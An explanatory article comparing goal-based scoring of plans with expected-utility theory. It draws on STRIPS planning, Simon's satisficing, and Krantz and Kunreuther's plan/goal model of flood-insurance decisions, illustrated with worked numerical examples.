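# Scoring plans by the goals they achieve instead of by their utility

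## Goals, plans, costs and utilities

Decision theory studies how agents choose, and ought to choose, between courses of action. An agent is anyone able to deliberate and act, usually a person, though much of the theory also applies to a firm or an aid organisation. On the standard account, the agent attaches a number to each possible outcome, and the best action is the one whose outcomes score highest on average. A second approach is to judge a plan by which of the agent's goals it would achieve, without converting those goals, or the money and time the plan takes, into a single measure of value. Versions of this approach exist in automated planning (the branch of computer science that develops programs for finding sequences of actions), psychology, operations research and the philosophy of action.

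For example, an aid team leaves at noon with three goals: to deliver vaccines (V), repair a pump (W), and return by 18:00 as promised (H). It has five plans to choose from, the last of which uses a helicopter.

| Plan | V: vaccines | W: pump | H: back by 18:00 | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes | 3 | $100 |
| B | no | yes | yes | 4 | $300 |
| C | yes | yes | no | 9 | $450 |
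| D | yes | yes | no | 10 | $600 |
| E | yes | yes | yes | 5 | $5,000 |

### Goals, plans and resources

A goal is a condition that a plan either brings about or does not, such as "the vaccines are delivered". Classical planning, the simplest model in automated planning, explicitly assumes that goals are yes-or-no conditions. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) lists this assumption with two others, that the planner knows the starting state completely and that actions have predictable effects. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, describe a goal as a partition of the possible states of the world into those that satisfy it and those that do not. The team's goal H, for example, treats a return at 18:01 the same as a return at midnight, because both are after 18:00.

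Dividing states into those that satisfy a goal and those that don't leaves out a good deal. Wellman and Doyle describe a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. In some states that satisfy this goal, the monkey waited a very long time for the bananas. In others the bananas are poor, or the monkey slipped on a peel along the way. The monkey may well prefer a state with no bananas to several of these.

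A plan is a course of action that an agent adopts to achieve one or more goals. The agent may fill in the details later. Planning researchers often use a stricter definition. In the University of Maryland's *Lecture slides for Acting, Planning, and Learning*, a plan is a sequence of actions, and it solves the problem if carrying it out from the initial state ends in a goal state. Krantz and Kunreuther (2007), in *Goals and plans in decision making*, prefer a looser definition because people rarely decide on every step in advance. Someone who plans to buy insurance has usually not decided how to get to the insurance agent's office, and can decide that when the trip becomes necessary. Krantz and Kunreuther also point out that chess players leave room in their plans for improvisation, since the game has too many branches to specify a move for every position. The aid team's plans are loose in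 the same way. Plan A commits the team to the vaccines and an early return, but not to a particular road.

A resource is something a plan uses up, such as money, hours or fuel. Krantz and Kunreuther distinguish resources from goals because plans use resources to achieve goals, but they concede that the same thing can be both. A person may spend money to achieve a goal, and may also have the goal of accumulating money. For the aid team, time is both a resource, measured by the hours in the table, and part of a goal, the deadline of 18:00. Plans A and B use different numbers of hours, but both meet the deadline. Models differ in how much resources matter. In the Maryland slides, cost is optional and can represent "money, time, something else". If the modeller leaves it out, every action costs 1.

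### Utility, common currency and exchange rates

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. The definition does not mention pleasure, welfare or usefulness, although the word "utility" suggests them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), an agent's preferences over a finite set of options have a utility function exactly when they are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. They are transitive if, whenever B is at least as good as A and C is at least as good as B, C is also at least as good as A.

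Where outcomes are uncertain, the theory uses expected utility, the average of the utilities of a plan's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ).

If a plan has a 90 per cent chance of an outcome with utility 10 and a 10 per cent chance of one with utility 2, its expected utility is 9.2. An agent who follows the theory picks the plan with the highest expected utility.

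Philosophers disagree about what utilities represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) distinguishes those who think utility corresponds to a real quantity, such as strength of desire, from those who regard it only as a convenient way to represent preferences. On both views, each consequence gets a real number. Any two real numbers can be ordered, so any two consequences can be compared, however different they are. The entry lists goods that seem to resist such comparison as one of the four main challenges to the theory.

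Krantz and Kunreuther call utility a "common currency", meaning a single measure of value into which an agent converts all its goals and costs. A common currency implies exchange rates, which are the amounts of one good or resource that an agent will give up for a unit of another. If the aid team would pay up to $50 to save an hour, its rate between money and time is $50 an hour. Suppose an hour saved adds 1 to the team's utility and a dollar saved adds 0.02. Dividing 1 by 0.02 gives the rate of $50 an hour, even if nobody on the team has ever thought about it. In the same way, a utility function that covers vaccines, pumps and promises fixes a rate between each pair of them, although the rate may change with the amounts involved.

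### Three kinds of scale

Which calculations make sense with a set of numbers depends on how much information the numbers carry. The usual classification comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had spent seven years on whether human sensation can be measured, and its members ended up disagreeing about what "measurement" means. Stevens proposed that there are several forms of measurement, which differ in how much the numbers can be changed and still preserve the information they carry.

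On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning. Race positions, for example, show who finished ahead of whom but not by how much. Numbering the first three runners 1, 5 and 40 would give the same information, as would any other numbers in the same order.

On an interval scale, the ratios of differences also carry meaning. Stevens's own example is temperature in Celsius. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, and this remains true in Fahrenheit, where the three readings are 50, 68 and 86. But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. The ratio of 2 becomes 1.36 in Fahrenheit, because each scale's zero is arbitrary. Multiplying all the values on an interval scale by a positive constant and adding another constant gives an equally good scale.

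A ratio scale has a true zero, so the ratios of the values themselves are also meaningful. The only change it allows is a change of unit. Hours of work are on such a scale: Plan D takes twice as long as Plan E, whether the team counts in hours or minutes.

Utility can be measured on an ordinal or an interval scale. Ordinal numbers are enough to show which of several certain outcomes an agent prefers. They are not enough when outcomes are uncertain, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. One gamble gives even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but changes the averages to 3 and 5, so the second gamble looks better. Both sets of numbers represent the same ordinal ranking, so the ranking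 alone doesn't determine which gamble to take.

Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, solved this by using gambles to measure the distances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example about holidays. Suppose you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and you find Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If you value lotteries by their expected utility, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Its utility is 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, and 4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5.

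Both sets of numbers represent the same preferences and give the same relative distances between options, but their ratios differ. Cardiff has a third more utility than Bangkok in the first set and a quarter more in the second, so neither ratio describes your preferences. Utility of this kind has no natural zero, unlike the dollars and hours in the aid team's table.

### One balance or several goods

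Utility theory converts every goal and cost into one number, and the agent should choose the plan with the highest number. Goal-based frameworks keep the goals as separate items, and either leave costs out or consider them separately. A single number is attractive partly for a mathematical reason, which Krantz and Kunreuther acknowledge: "maximise" has a clear meaning for single numbers but no natural meaning for lists of several, because one list can be higher in its first entry and lower in its second. But they argue that the preferences a utility function is supposed to record sometimes do not exist until somebody asks for them. In such cases, they argue, people construct their preferences on the spot, and the result depends on the occasion.

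Krantz and Kunreuther trace the disagreement to Plato and Aristotle. For Plato's side, they quote a passage in which Socrates compares choosing to weighing on a balance: "Like a practised weigher, put pleasant things and painful in the scales" (1924 translation). The passage comes from the *Protagoras*, but they wrongly identify it as the *Symposium*. Near and remote pleasures and pains are weighed together, and the heavier side decides the action. Socrates argues that people do what they know to be bad because they measure wrongly. A pleasure close at hand looks larger than it is, as a nearby object does, and an "art of measurement" would correct the error.

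Socrates has to persuade Protagoras to accept a premise before they can weigh pleasures against pains. Protagoras at first thinks it safer to say that some pleasant things are not good and some painful things are not bad. The weighing begins only after he agrees that people can name no end except pleasure and pain by which they call things good or bad. Given that premise, vaccines and promises differ only in how much pleasure they lead to. A reader who rejects it needs another reason to think that both can be measured on a single scale. Modern utility theorists look for that reason in the structure of preferences, and don't need to claim that pleasure is the only good.

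Krantz and Kunreuther suggest that Aristotle, in the *Ethics*, can "perhaps" be read as emphasising several goods and holding that how they are combined should depend on the occasion. They call their own theory "more Aristotelian". In it, the decision maker evaluates plans against goals and can choose among rules for combining those goals, one of which is still a weighted sum.

Unlike Aristotle, Wellman and Doyle hold that preference is the fundamental notion and that goals are a approximation to it, useful because they limit the search for a plan and give a simple test for when to stop. On their view, a ranking by goals is a rough version of a utility function. Krantz and Kunreuther would instead see the utility function as one of several tools for making decisions.

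### The aid team's plans, by goals alone

If the team ignores hours and dollars and looks only at V, W and H, plans C and D are equal. Both achieve the vaccine and pump goals and miss the deadline, so the goals give the team no reason to prefer C, although it is an hour shorter and $150 cheaper. More generally, Wellman and Doyle write that goals provide "no basis for choosing among alternative plans that ensure achievement of goals". To choose C, the team need only hold that less time and less money are better, other things equal. It doesn't have to decide how many dollars an hour is worth, because D is worse on both counts (it is a dominated plan).

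Plan E achieves every goal that any other plan achieves, plus at least one more. A ranking by goals alone therefore puts E first, whatever importance the team gives to each goal. E would rank first whether it cost $5,000 or $500,000, because the ranking doesn't include cost.

This second result depends on taking "by goals alone" literally, which Wellman and Doyle do not. Under their definition, one outcome ranks above another on goals only if it satisfies every goal the other satisfies and the two are otherwise the same. They add the second condition to avoid what they call the unrealistic claim that any outcome achieving a goal is better than any that does not. Plan E would then rank above Plan C if both took the same time and money. They do not, so the definition leaves the two unranked, and for the same reason it leaves C and D unranked instead of tied. The definition avoids the absurd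 helicopter result because it ranks almost none of the five plans against each other.

Any two plans can be compared once the goals and hours have prices. The planning model in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (2014) scores a plan by the total utility of what it achieves minus its cost. Suppose, using invented figures, that the team values V at $2,000, W at $1,000, H at $500 and each hour at $50. Plan A then scores $2,250, C $2,100, D $1,900 and B $1,000, while E drops from first place to last at minus $1,750. If the team had valued H, the promise, at $300, A would have scored $2,050 and the team would have chosen C, which gets them home at 21:00.

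## The goal test: a plan passes or fails

The simplest way to score plans without measuring their utility is a goal test, which passes a plan if it achieves every required goal and fails it otherwise. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson gave the test a precise form in STRIPS, a planning program they published in 1971. *Planning and decision theory* (Haddawy and Rendell, 1990) reports that most planning programs at the time still used some variation of STRIPS's way of describing problems.

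### A STRIPS problem, step by step

A STRIPS problem describes the world as a list of facts, such as "the car is at the old apartment". The initial state lists the facts that hold at the start, and the goal lists the facts that must hold at the end. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which delete facts from the list and add new ones. All other facts stay the same. An earlier planner by Cordell Green lacked this last rule, so its user had to state separately that moving a block does not change its size, that it does not change its colour, and so on.

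*An Overview of Planning Under Uncertainty* (Blythe, 1999) gives the example of Blythe moving his kitchen china to a new apartment. At the start, the unbroken china and the car are at the old apartment. The goal is to have the china at the new apartment, unbroken. Three actions are available.

| Action | Preconditions | Deletes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pack the china | none | nothing | the china is packed |
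| Put the china in the car | the china and the car are in the same place | nothing | the china is in the car |
| Drive from one place to another | the car is at the first place; the china is in the car | the car and the china are at the first place | the car and the china are at the second place |

Take the plan "pack, put in the car, drive to the new apartment". Packing has no preconditions, so it can go first, and it adds the fact that the china is packed. The china and the car are both at the old apartment, so the second action is possible. It puts the china in the car, which meets the remaining precondition for driving. Driving deletes the two facts that place the car and the china at the old apartment and adds two that place them at the new one. No action adds "the china is broken". Both parts of the goal therefore hold in the final state, and the plan passes.

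A plan that leaves out the packing also passes, because packing is not a precondition of driving. So does a plan that drives to the new apartment and then makes any number of round trips to the old one. All these plans are solutions, and the test scores them equally.

Blythe then makes the drive risky. Unpacked china now arrives unbroken with probability 0.7, and packed china with probability 0.95. If packing itself works only half the time, the three-action plan succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.825. The planner can now rank plans by their chance of success, and packing improves a plan's rank. But some planners apply a second pass/fail test to the probabilities. Buridan, for example, stops when it finds a plan whose chance of success exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, it would accept the plan with reliable packing, which succeeds with probability 0.95, and would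 not look for one that succeeds with probability 0.99.

### What happens to everything else

A goal test does not take the cost of actions into account. If the aid team requires only the vaccines and the pump, plans C, D and E all pass, whatever they cost. The team can exclude E, the helicopter plan, by adding a resource limit, such as "spend no more than $1,000", but C and D still tie because spending affects the result only when it exceeds the limit.

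The goal test treats time the same way, as a deadline, so a team that will be home by 17:59 gains nothing by hurrying. The original STRIPS cannot express a deadline without some addition, because it has no clock and its goals are conditions on the final state. Haddawy and Rendell point out that it also cannot represent a goal such as "stay healthy the rest of your life", which has to hold throughout. Later researchers developed planning languages that represent time explicitly.

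A partly met goal counts as unmet. If the team's goal is to deliver 100 doses, a plan that delivers 90 fails, as does a plan that delivers none. If the team lowers the goal to 90 doses, a plan that delivers 89 still fails. Making each dose a separate goal does not help if the plan must still achieve all of them. The team could instead give credit for each goal achieved, as some later planners do, but Blythe warns that this needs care. In his own problem, the two goals are that the china is at the new apartment and that it is not broken. A plan that delivers a box of fragments achieves the first goal, but he writes that it should not receive half the credit.

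Side effects count only if a goal mentions them, so every plan passes if there are no goals. Suppose you want a cup of tea and you get one, but a vase breaks while someone is making it. If the tea was your only goal, the plan passes, even though you did not want the vase broken. Blythe's second goal is there to rule out a similar case, in which the china arrives smashed at the new apartment. You can add an unbroken vase to your list of goals, and then a clean carpet and the neighbour's sleep. Each addition rules out some bad plans, but the remaining plans may still differ greatly in ways the list does not cover.

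### Reasons for scoring this way

One reason to use a goal test is that the search can stop at the first plan that passes. A planner that looks for the best plan cannot stop there, because an unexamined plan may be better. Blythe notes that searching the whole space of plans for the one with the highest expected utility is usually not feasible. Even finding the expected utility of a single plan can take too much computation when the plan has many possible outcomes. He adds that decision theory gives no guidance on how to construct a good plan.

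A goal also gives the search a starting point, and STRIPS works backwards from it. To get the china to the new apartment, the program looks for an action that would put it there and finds driving. Driving requires the china to be in the car, so this becomes a subgoal. Putting the china in the car achieves it, and the preconditions of that action already hold in the initial state. The program has found a plan by considering only actions that contribute to the goal. If each final state had only a number, the program could not break it down into subgoals in this way.

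STRIPS also splits a goal with several parts and works on the parts one at a time, but achieving one part may undo another. If the aid team first achieves "everyone is home" and then sets out to repair the pump, the first part no longer holds. STRIPS therefore simulates the assembled plan to check that all the parts hold at the end. If they don't, it goes back and tries another way, which can be very slow.

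The third reason is that nobody has to state trade-offs. The aid team can say that it requires the vaccines and the pump without deciding how many hours or dollars each is worth. Robert Wilensky, a planning researcher, proposed giving each goal a value and adding the values up. Haddawy and Rendell object that he did not explain where the values come from, and that the value of one goal often depends on whether the agent achieves another. They take these problems as a reason to move towards decision theory, but someone who can't supply the values might equally take them as a reason to do without values.

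### Simon's case for "good enough"

Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, had proposed pass/fail scoring as an account of human choice sixteen years before STRIPS. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he set out to revise the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows his options, has stable preferences and can calculate which option is best. He saw no evidence that people do, or can do, such calculations when a choice is complex. He later called his alternative "satisficing", which means choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best.

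In the simplest version, every outcome has a value of 1 (satisfactory) or 0 (unsatisfactory). The chooser first identifies some satisfactory outcomes, then looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all among them. Simon thought chess players do something like this when they look for a move that leads to a clearly won position. He tried the method on two middle-game positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, would allow about 10²⁴ variations, but he had to examine fewer than 100. This was a rough estimate from his own play, but the reduction is so large that its exact size hardly matters.

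Simon's other example is a man selling his house, who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Simon raises the objection that $16,000 and $25,000 both pass, yet any rational seller would prefer $25,000. One of his answers is that a two-valued score may be a good approximation if extra money matters much less above a certain point. Another is that the seller may never face the two offers together, because he has to accept or refuse each offer before he hears the next.

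In an appendix, Simon works out what the acceptance price should then be. On any day, the seller should accept an offer if it exceeds what he can expect to get by refusing it and choosing well afterwards. Suppose, with invented figures, that he has three days to sell and receives one offer a day, equally likely to be $12,000, $16,000 or $20,000. On the last day he must take the offer he gets, which averages $16,000. So on the second day he should hold out for at least $16,000. He then gets $20,000 a third of the time and an average of $16,000 otherwise, or $17,333 overall. On the first day, he should therefore refuse $16,000 and accept only $20,000.

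This answers the objection, but the seller has to set the level of his daily pass/fail test by maximising the expected sale price. Simon acknowledges that this requires virtually complete information about future offers. He suggests that a seller without it will start with a high price, watch what offers come in and adjust until he accepts one. This seller does not calculate the best policy to set his target, and he may do worse than he could have done.

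Simon then extends the method to choices involving several kinds of value. Traditional theory, he writes, "does not tolerate the incomparability of oranges and apples". Someone choosing between jobs may care about salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is, which have no common unit. Simon gives each its own target, and a job is satisfactory if it meets all of them. If Vᵢ is the job's level on the i-th value and kᵢ is the target, this means Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every i. A job with an intolerable climate fails, however high its salary. If several jobs pass, the chooser takes the first one found.

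Simon compares this to a distinction in linear programming, a mathematical method for allocating resources. A plan for mobilising an economy is feasible if it needs no more workers or steel than the economy has. An optimal plan is the best of the feasible ones. If the planner asks only that the result exceed a set amount, that requirement becomes one more limit, and the planner can stop at any plan that meets all the limits. The aid team's spending limit and deadline work in the same way.

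### An organism with several needs

In a second paper, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), Simon asked how simple a creature's method of choosing could be if it only had to survive. *How the threat of losses makes people explore more than the promise of gains* describes his model as a toy organism whose only goal is to eat. The organism can store a limited amount of energy, and it explores a plane with scattered heaps of food, or a maze of branching paths, until it finds a meal. Once its energy passes a certain level, it rests.

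The maze version allows a calculation of the organism's chance of survival. Let p be the proportion of branch points that have food, and d the number of paths leading on from each point. The organism can see v moves ahead and can make H moves between meals before it starves. Each move brings about dᵛ new points into view. If food lies at random, the probability that none of the new points has any is (1 − p) raised to the power dᵛ. The organism needs v moves to reach food at the edge of its sight, so it has H − v moves in which to spot some. Its probability of starving before the next meal is therefore

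P(starving) = (1 − p)^((H − v)·dᵛ).

Suppose, using invented figures, that one point in 1,000 has food, three paths lead on from each point, and the organism sees four moves ahead and can make 64 moves between meals. Each move reveals 81 new points, and the organism has 60 moves to find food and four to reach it. It starves about once in 129 searches. If it could store a quarter more energy, enough for 80 moves, it would starve about once in 470 searches. If it could instead see a quarter further, five moves ahead, it would starve about once in 1.7 million. Seeing further helps so much because the number of visible points grows exponentially with distance. The organism doesn't compare one meal with another in any of these cases.

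The same method can serve an organism that also needs water. It stores food and water separately, watches for both as it explores, and goes to whichever it is running short of. If it has time to visit both, its chance of failing to find one or the other is at most the sum of the two separate chances. Simon wrote in his autobiography, *Models of My Life*, that the 1956 paper showed how an organism could meet "a multiplicity of needs and wants at a satisfactory level". He argued that it needs no utility function to do this, and no marginal rates of substitution, which are the rates at which it would trade small amounts of one good for another.

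Simon's organism can avoid that decision because resources in its world are plentiful enough. If both stores run low together and it can reach only one source in time, separate targets do not determine where it should go. Even with one need, a harsher environment changes the problem. *Foraging as an evidence accumulation process* (2018), a mathematical model of how animals decide when to leave a patch of food, points out that when food is scarce, survival depends on maximising the rate of finding it. The paper represents satisficing with a utility function that depends on how much energy the environment offers. The modelled animal's decisions are close to optimal when energy is scarce and depart from the optimum when it is plentiful. This is compatible with Simon's claim, which was about what the organism has to calculate. A biologist may still find a utility function useful for describing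 what the organism does.

### Better successes and conflicting goals

The standard objection to the goal test has two parts. The first is that it cannot rate one successful plan above another. Haddawy and Rendell complain that STRIPS offers "only a simple binary criterion" and cannot represent a goal such as getting to Tucson on as little fuel as possible. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make the same criticism in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, observing that many routes will get a taxi to its destination, but some are quicker, safer or cheaper than others.

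Second, the test cannot settle conflicts between goals. Speed and safety often conflict in a taxi, and Russell and Norvig hold that a utility function specifies the right trade-off. The aid team is in a similar position without the helicopter. None of plans A to D achieves all three goals, so all four fail, just as staying at base all afternoon would. Haddawy and Rendell argue that an agent who has to drop some goals, or achieve them only partly, needs a way to evaluate the combinations that remain.

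Simon's 1955 reply to both parts was that targets move. When a person finds satisfactory options easily, the target rises, and fewer options pass. When the person finds none, the target falls until an option passes. Simon called this a "vague principle", but he thought it would usually leave the person with at least one satisfactory option and not too many.

He also described a second adjustment, in which someone who finds nothing satisfactory keeps the target and looks for more options. In what he calls "crude empiricism", Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to calculate the odds. They were extremely reluctant to choose from the options he offered and tried to invent safer ones. He suggests that the more persistent choosers are, the more they will widen the search instead of lowering their target. *Modeling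 Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021), which turns his account into an algorithm, treats the two adjustments as possible substitutes or complements.

The reply works best for a series of similar choices about a single quantity. A seller who gets three good offers in a week, for example, can raise his price. The reply helps less when someone already has two passing plans and must choose between them now. If the aid team requires only the vaccines and the pump, plans C and E both pass, and E saves four hours but costs $4,550 more. Lowering the spending limit would eliminate E, and requiring an earlier finish would eliminate C. The team has to decide which target to tighten, and it can't work that out from how easily it found passing plans.

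The same difficulty arises in reverse when goals conflict. If the team cannot have the helicopter, it must either lower one of three targets or spend the afternoon looking for a sixth plan. Plan C passes if the deadline moves to 21:00, Plan A passes if the team gives up the pump, and Plan B passes if it gives up the vaccines. Simon saw that if the chooser could measure both results and the cost of searching in money or utility, it could calculate how long to keep searching. But his central argument is that people generally do not know these costs and have no set of weights for comparing one kind of result with another. That explains why the aid team might use separate targets, but not which one it should lower.

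## Scoring a plan against several goals at once

With Simon's separate targets, the aid team can see which plans fall short but cannot choose between plans that fall short in different ways. Krantz and Kunreuther give each goal a value and each plan a chance of achieving it, so a plan can get credit for some goals even if it misses others. They develop the model mainly for insurance, which is an especially hard test for a rival theory because economists usually explain insurance by expected utility.

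### Events as columns or goals as columns

Utility theorists often set out a risky decision as a table, with a row for each plan and a column for each event that might happen, such as a flood or no flood. Each cell holds the plan's outcome if that event occurs. The theorist has to give each outcome one utility, even when it has several parts, such as the repair bill, frightening night and long period of regret that an uninsured owner faces when their house floods. A plan's expected utility is the average of the utilities in its row, weighted by the probabilities of the events.

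Krantz and Kunreuther keep the rows but make each column a goal. Each cell holds a decision weight, w, which is usually the probability that the plan achieves the goal. The weight can be lower than that probability if the plan achieves the goal late or only in part. The uncertain events still matter, because they determine the probabilities of success. Each goal also has a value, v, which is how much the decision maker cares about it in the present situation.

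To rank the plans, the decision maker needs a rule for combining the values and weights. Krantz and Kunreuther do not commit to one. They cite "anecdotal evidence, at least" that people use many different rules, and they regard choosing a rule as part of making the decision. A researcher who wants to infer goal values from someone's choices must therefore assume a rule first.

### Whether to buy flood insurance

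In their main example, a homeowner can buy the only flood policy on offer or go without. They assume, for illustration, that in any year there is a 0.85 chance of no flood, 0.09 of a flood that does little damage, 0.04 of a damaging flood and 0.02 of a destructive one. The owner has up to eight goals.

| Goal | Buy | Don't buy | Effect of buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feel justified | 0.15 | 0.85 | −0.70 |
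| Avoid even a small loss | 0 | 0.85 | −0.85 |
| Avoid a major loss | 1 | 0.94 | +0.06 |
| Avoid a catastrophic loss | 1 | 0.98 | +0.02 |
| Avoid chronic anxiety | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Avoid acute anxiety in a flood | "mostly" | 0.85 | no figure |
| Avoid major regret | 1 | 0.94 | +0.06 |
| Avoid vast regret | 1 | 0.98 | +0.02 |

Each probability in the table is the sum of the probabilities of those of the four events in which the goal is achieved. An uninsured owner avoids a major loss if there is no flood or a nearly harmless one, so the probability is 0.85 + 0.09 = 0.94. Adding the 0.04 for a damaging flood gives 0.98 for avoiding a catastrophic loss. A buyer never avoids a small loss, because the premium is one. A buyer feels justified only if a flood comes, which has a probability of 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.15.

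Protection from ruin is the usual reason for buying insurance, but here it raises the chance of achieving a goal by only 0.02. An owner who buys must therefore value that goal very highly, or care about something else, such as freedom from worry. The table also leaves out the size of the premium. Premiums of $200 and $400 would produce the same row, unless the owner has a further goal that separates them. (Elsewhere in the paper, "avoiding highly burdensome insurance premium payments" is a goal.)

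### Four rules for choosing

The most familiar rule multiplies each goal's value by its decision weight and adds up the results:

score of a plan = w₁·v₁ + w₂·v₂ + … + wₙ·vₙ.

Suppose, with invented values, that the owner cares only about money and assigns a value of 1 to avoiding even a small loss, 10 to avoiding a major loss and 50 to avoiding a catastrophic one. The values add up, so an owner who loses nothing earns all three. Buying scores 10 + 50 = 60. Not buying scores 0.85 × 1 + 0.94 × 10 + 0.98 × 50 = 59.25, so the owner buys.

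The table with events as columns gives the same answer. Without insurance, the four events leave the owner with utilities of 61, 60, 50 and 0, and their probability-weighted average is again 59.25. Krantz and Kunreuther accept that the two layouts hold the same information if the values are fixed and add up. They still prefer goals as columns because it is easier to ask people how much they want to avoid regret than to ask about a large loss combined with chronic anxiety, acute anxiety, major hassles and regret. They also think the values change with the situation and people often use a rule other than the weighted sum.

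One such rule is to compare two plans goal by goal and pick the one that does better on more goals. Krantz and Kunreuther apply it to three insurance plans.

| Plan | Avoid catastrophic loss | Avoid regret over a modest loss | Keep the premium low |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | excellent | OK | poor |
| B | OK | poor | excellent |
| C | poor | excellent | OK |

Plan A beats Plan B on the first two goals and loses on the third, so it wins by two to one. Plan B beats Plan C on catastrophic loss and on the premium. Plan C beats Plan A on regret and on the premium. The owner therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. These preferences are intransitive, meaning they form a cycle, so no plan is best under the rule. If the owner compares A with B first and then compares the winner with C, C wins. Starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with C and A leads to B.

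The psychologist Amos Tversky described a different rule, which gives disproportionate weight to large differences. One step, from poor to OK or from OK to excellent, counts as 1. Plan B is two steps better than A on the premium and one step worse on each of the other two goals, so the plain differences add up to 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. If the owner cubes the differences before adding them, the result is 8 − 1 − 1 = 6 in favour of B. The same calculation favours C over B and A over C, so every preference in the cycle is reversed.

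| Comparison | Majority of goals | Cubed differences |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | A, by 2 to 1 | B, by 6 |
| B or C | B, by 2 to 1 | C, by 6 |
| C or A | C, by 2 to 1 | A, by 6 |

A weighted sum cannot produce either cycle as long as the values stay fixed, because it gives each plan a single score and the scores can be ranked. Krantz and Kunreuther guess that people count goals when they deliberate and find the trade-offs difficult, but look for the largest difference when time is short. They cite an experiment by Russo and Dosher in which some subjects chose the option that was better on most dimensions.

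Counting goals also lets the aid team consider money and time without deciding how much each is worth. Suppose it adds "spend less" and "take less time" to its three goals. Plan A then beats the helicopter plan, E, by two to one, because A is cheaper and faster while E is better only on the pump. But A would win by the same margin if the helicopter cost $101 instead of $5,000. The count also depends on how the team divides up its goals. If it split the pump repair into "clean water for the school" and "clean water for the clinic", A and E would tie.

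A threshold rule sets a minimum chance of success, as Buridan's test does, for one or more goals separately, and it works with any number of plans. An owner who wants to be "pretty likely" to avoid a catastrophic loss rules out Plan C, and one who wants to be "nearly certain" of avoiding it is left with only Plan A. No plan passes if the owner wants to be nearly certain of avoiding both catastrophe and regret. Krantz and Kunreuther suspect that this is one of the most common rules, and they say it is easiest to observe in public decisions. For example, officials who approve a bridge want a good chance that it will stay within budget, carry the traffic, be safe and last a long time, and they set the highest threshold for safety.

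Thresholds could also explain why people go without insurance against disasters. The uninsured homeowner has a 0.98 chance of avoiding catastrophe, and may think that is high enough. Krantz and Kunreuther support this with an experiment by McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, in which people could insure against a 0.01 chance of losing $10, an expected loss of 10 cents. More than a quarter of the participants would pay nothing, while about a fifth would pay at least 40 cents. The answers should not split like this if everyone overweighted small probabilities, or everyone underweighted them, in the same way. Different thresholds would explain the split, but so would differences in how heavily individuals weight a 1 per cent chance.

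People can combine these rules. *Individuals' Decisions in the Presence of Multiple Goals* (Dellaert, Swait and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of someone choosing a dessert who wants to avoid gaining weight and to eat something tasty. The person may set a threshold for each goal and settle on a tropical fruit dessert, or decide that only taste matters this evening and have the chocolate mousse. Formally, a chooser might maximise w₃G₃ + w₄G₄ among the options for which G₁ ≥ τ, where each G measures how well an option achieves a goal and τ is a threshold. The first goal is then a pass/fail test, and the weights w₃ and w₄ set the exchange rate between the other two.

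### Cancelled policies and loved vases

Krantz and Kunreuther report that many people buy flood insurance after a flood and cancel it after several years without one, citing Kunreuther, Sanderson and Vetschera's *A behavioral model of the adoption of protective activities* (1985). When researchers asked, most owners said that the probability of a flood and the likely damage were about the same as before, which suggests that they didn't cancel because they had come to think floods were less likely.

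The plan/goal model can explain the cancellations by a change in values, with no change in probabilities. The owner who gives 1, 10 and 50 to the three financial goals might also give 2 to feeling justified and, just after a flood, 3 to avoiding chronic anxiety. Buying then scores 63.3 and not buying scores 60.95. After some years without a flood, the memory has faded and avoiding anxiety is worth only 0.5. Buying now scores 60.8, less than the unchanged 60.95 for not buying, so the owner cancels. Krantz and Kunreuther admit that this process may be hard to distinguish from another, in which people who learn about rare events from experience give them too little weight until one happens again.

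Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther (2012), in *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)*, analysed the whole portfolio of the federal programme that provides most American flood insurance. They found that new policies taken out between 2001 and 2009 had a median life of two to four years, which varied little over time or with the level of flood hazard. The short tenures are consistent with owners dropping insurance as their anxiety fades, but they do not establish it, since owners may also drop a policy because money is tight or because they have sold the house.

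Other research points to financial motives. According to *Understanding the role of home equity in flood insurance demand*, insurance take-up rises and falls with home equity, the part of a house's value not owed to a lender. An owner with little equity can default on the mortgage after a flood and leave much of the loss to the lender, so the mortgage already acts as a kind of insurance. Collier, Huber and colleagues (2021) studied owners of repeatedly flooded properties, who hold 1 per cent of policies but account for 25 to 30 per cent of claims. Congress began to phase out their subsidies so that their premiums would eventually equal their expected claims, and about a quarter of these owners stopped insuring in response. The simplest utility theory does not easily explain this, because a risk-averse owner with no other protection should accept insurance at that price. Fading memories do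 not easily explain it either, given how often these houses flood.

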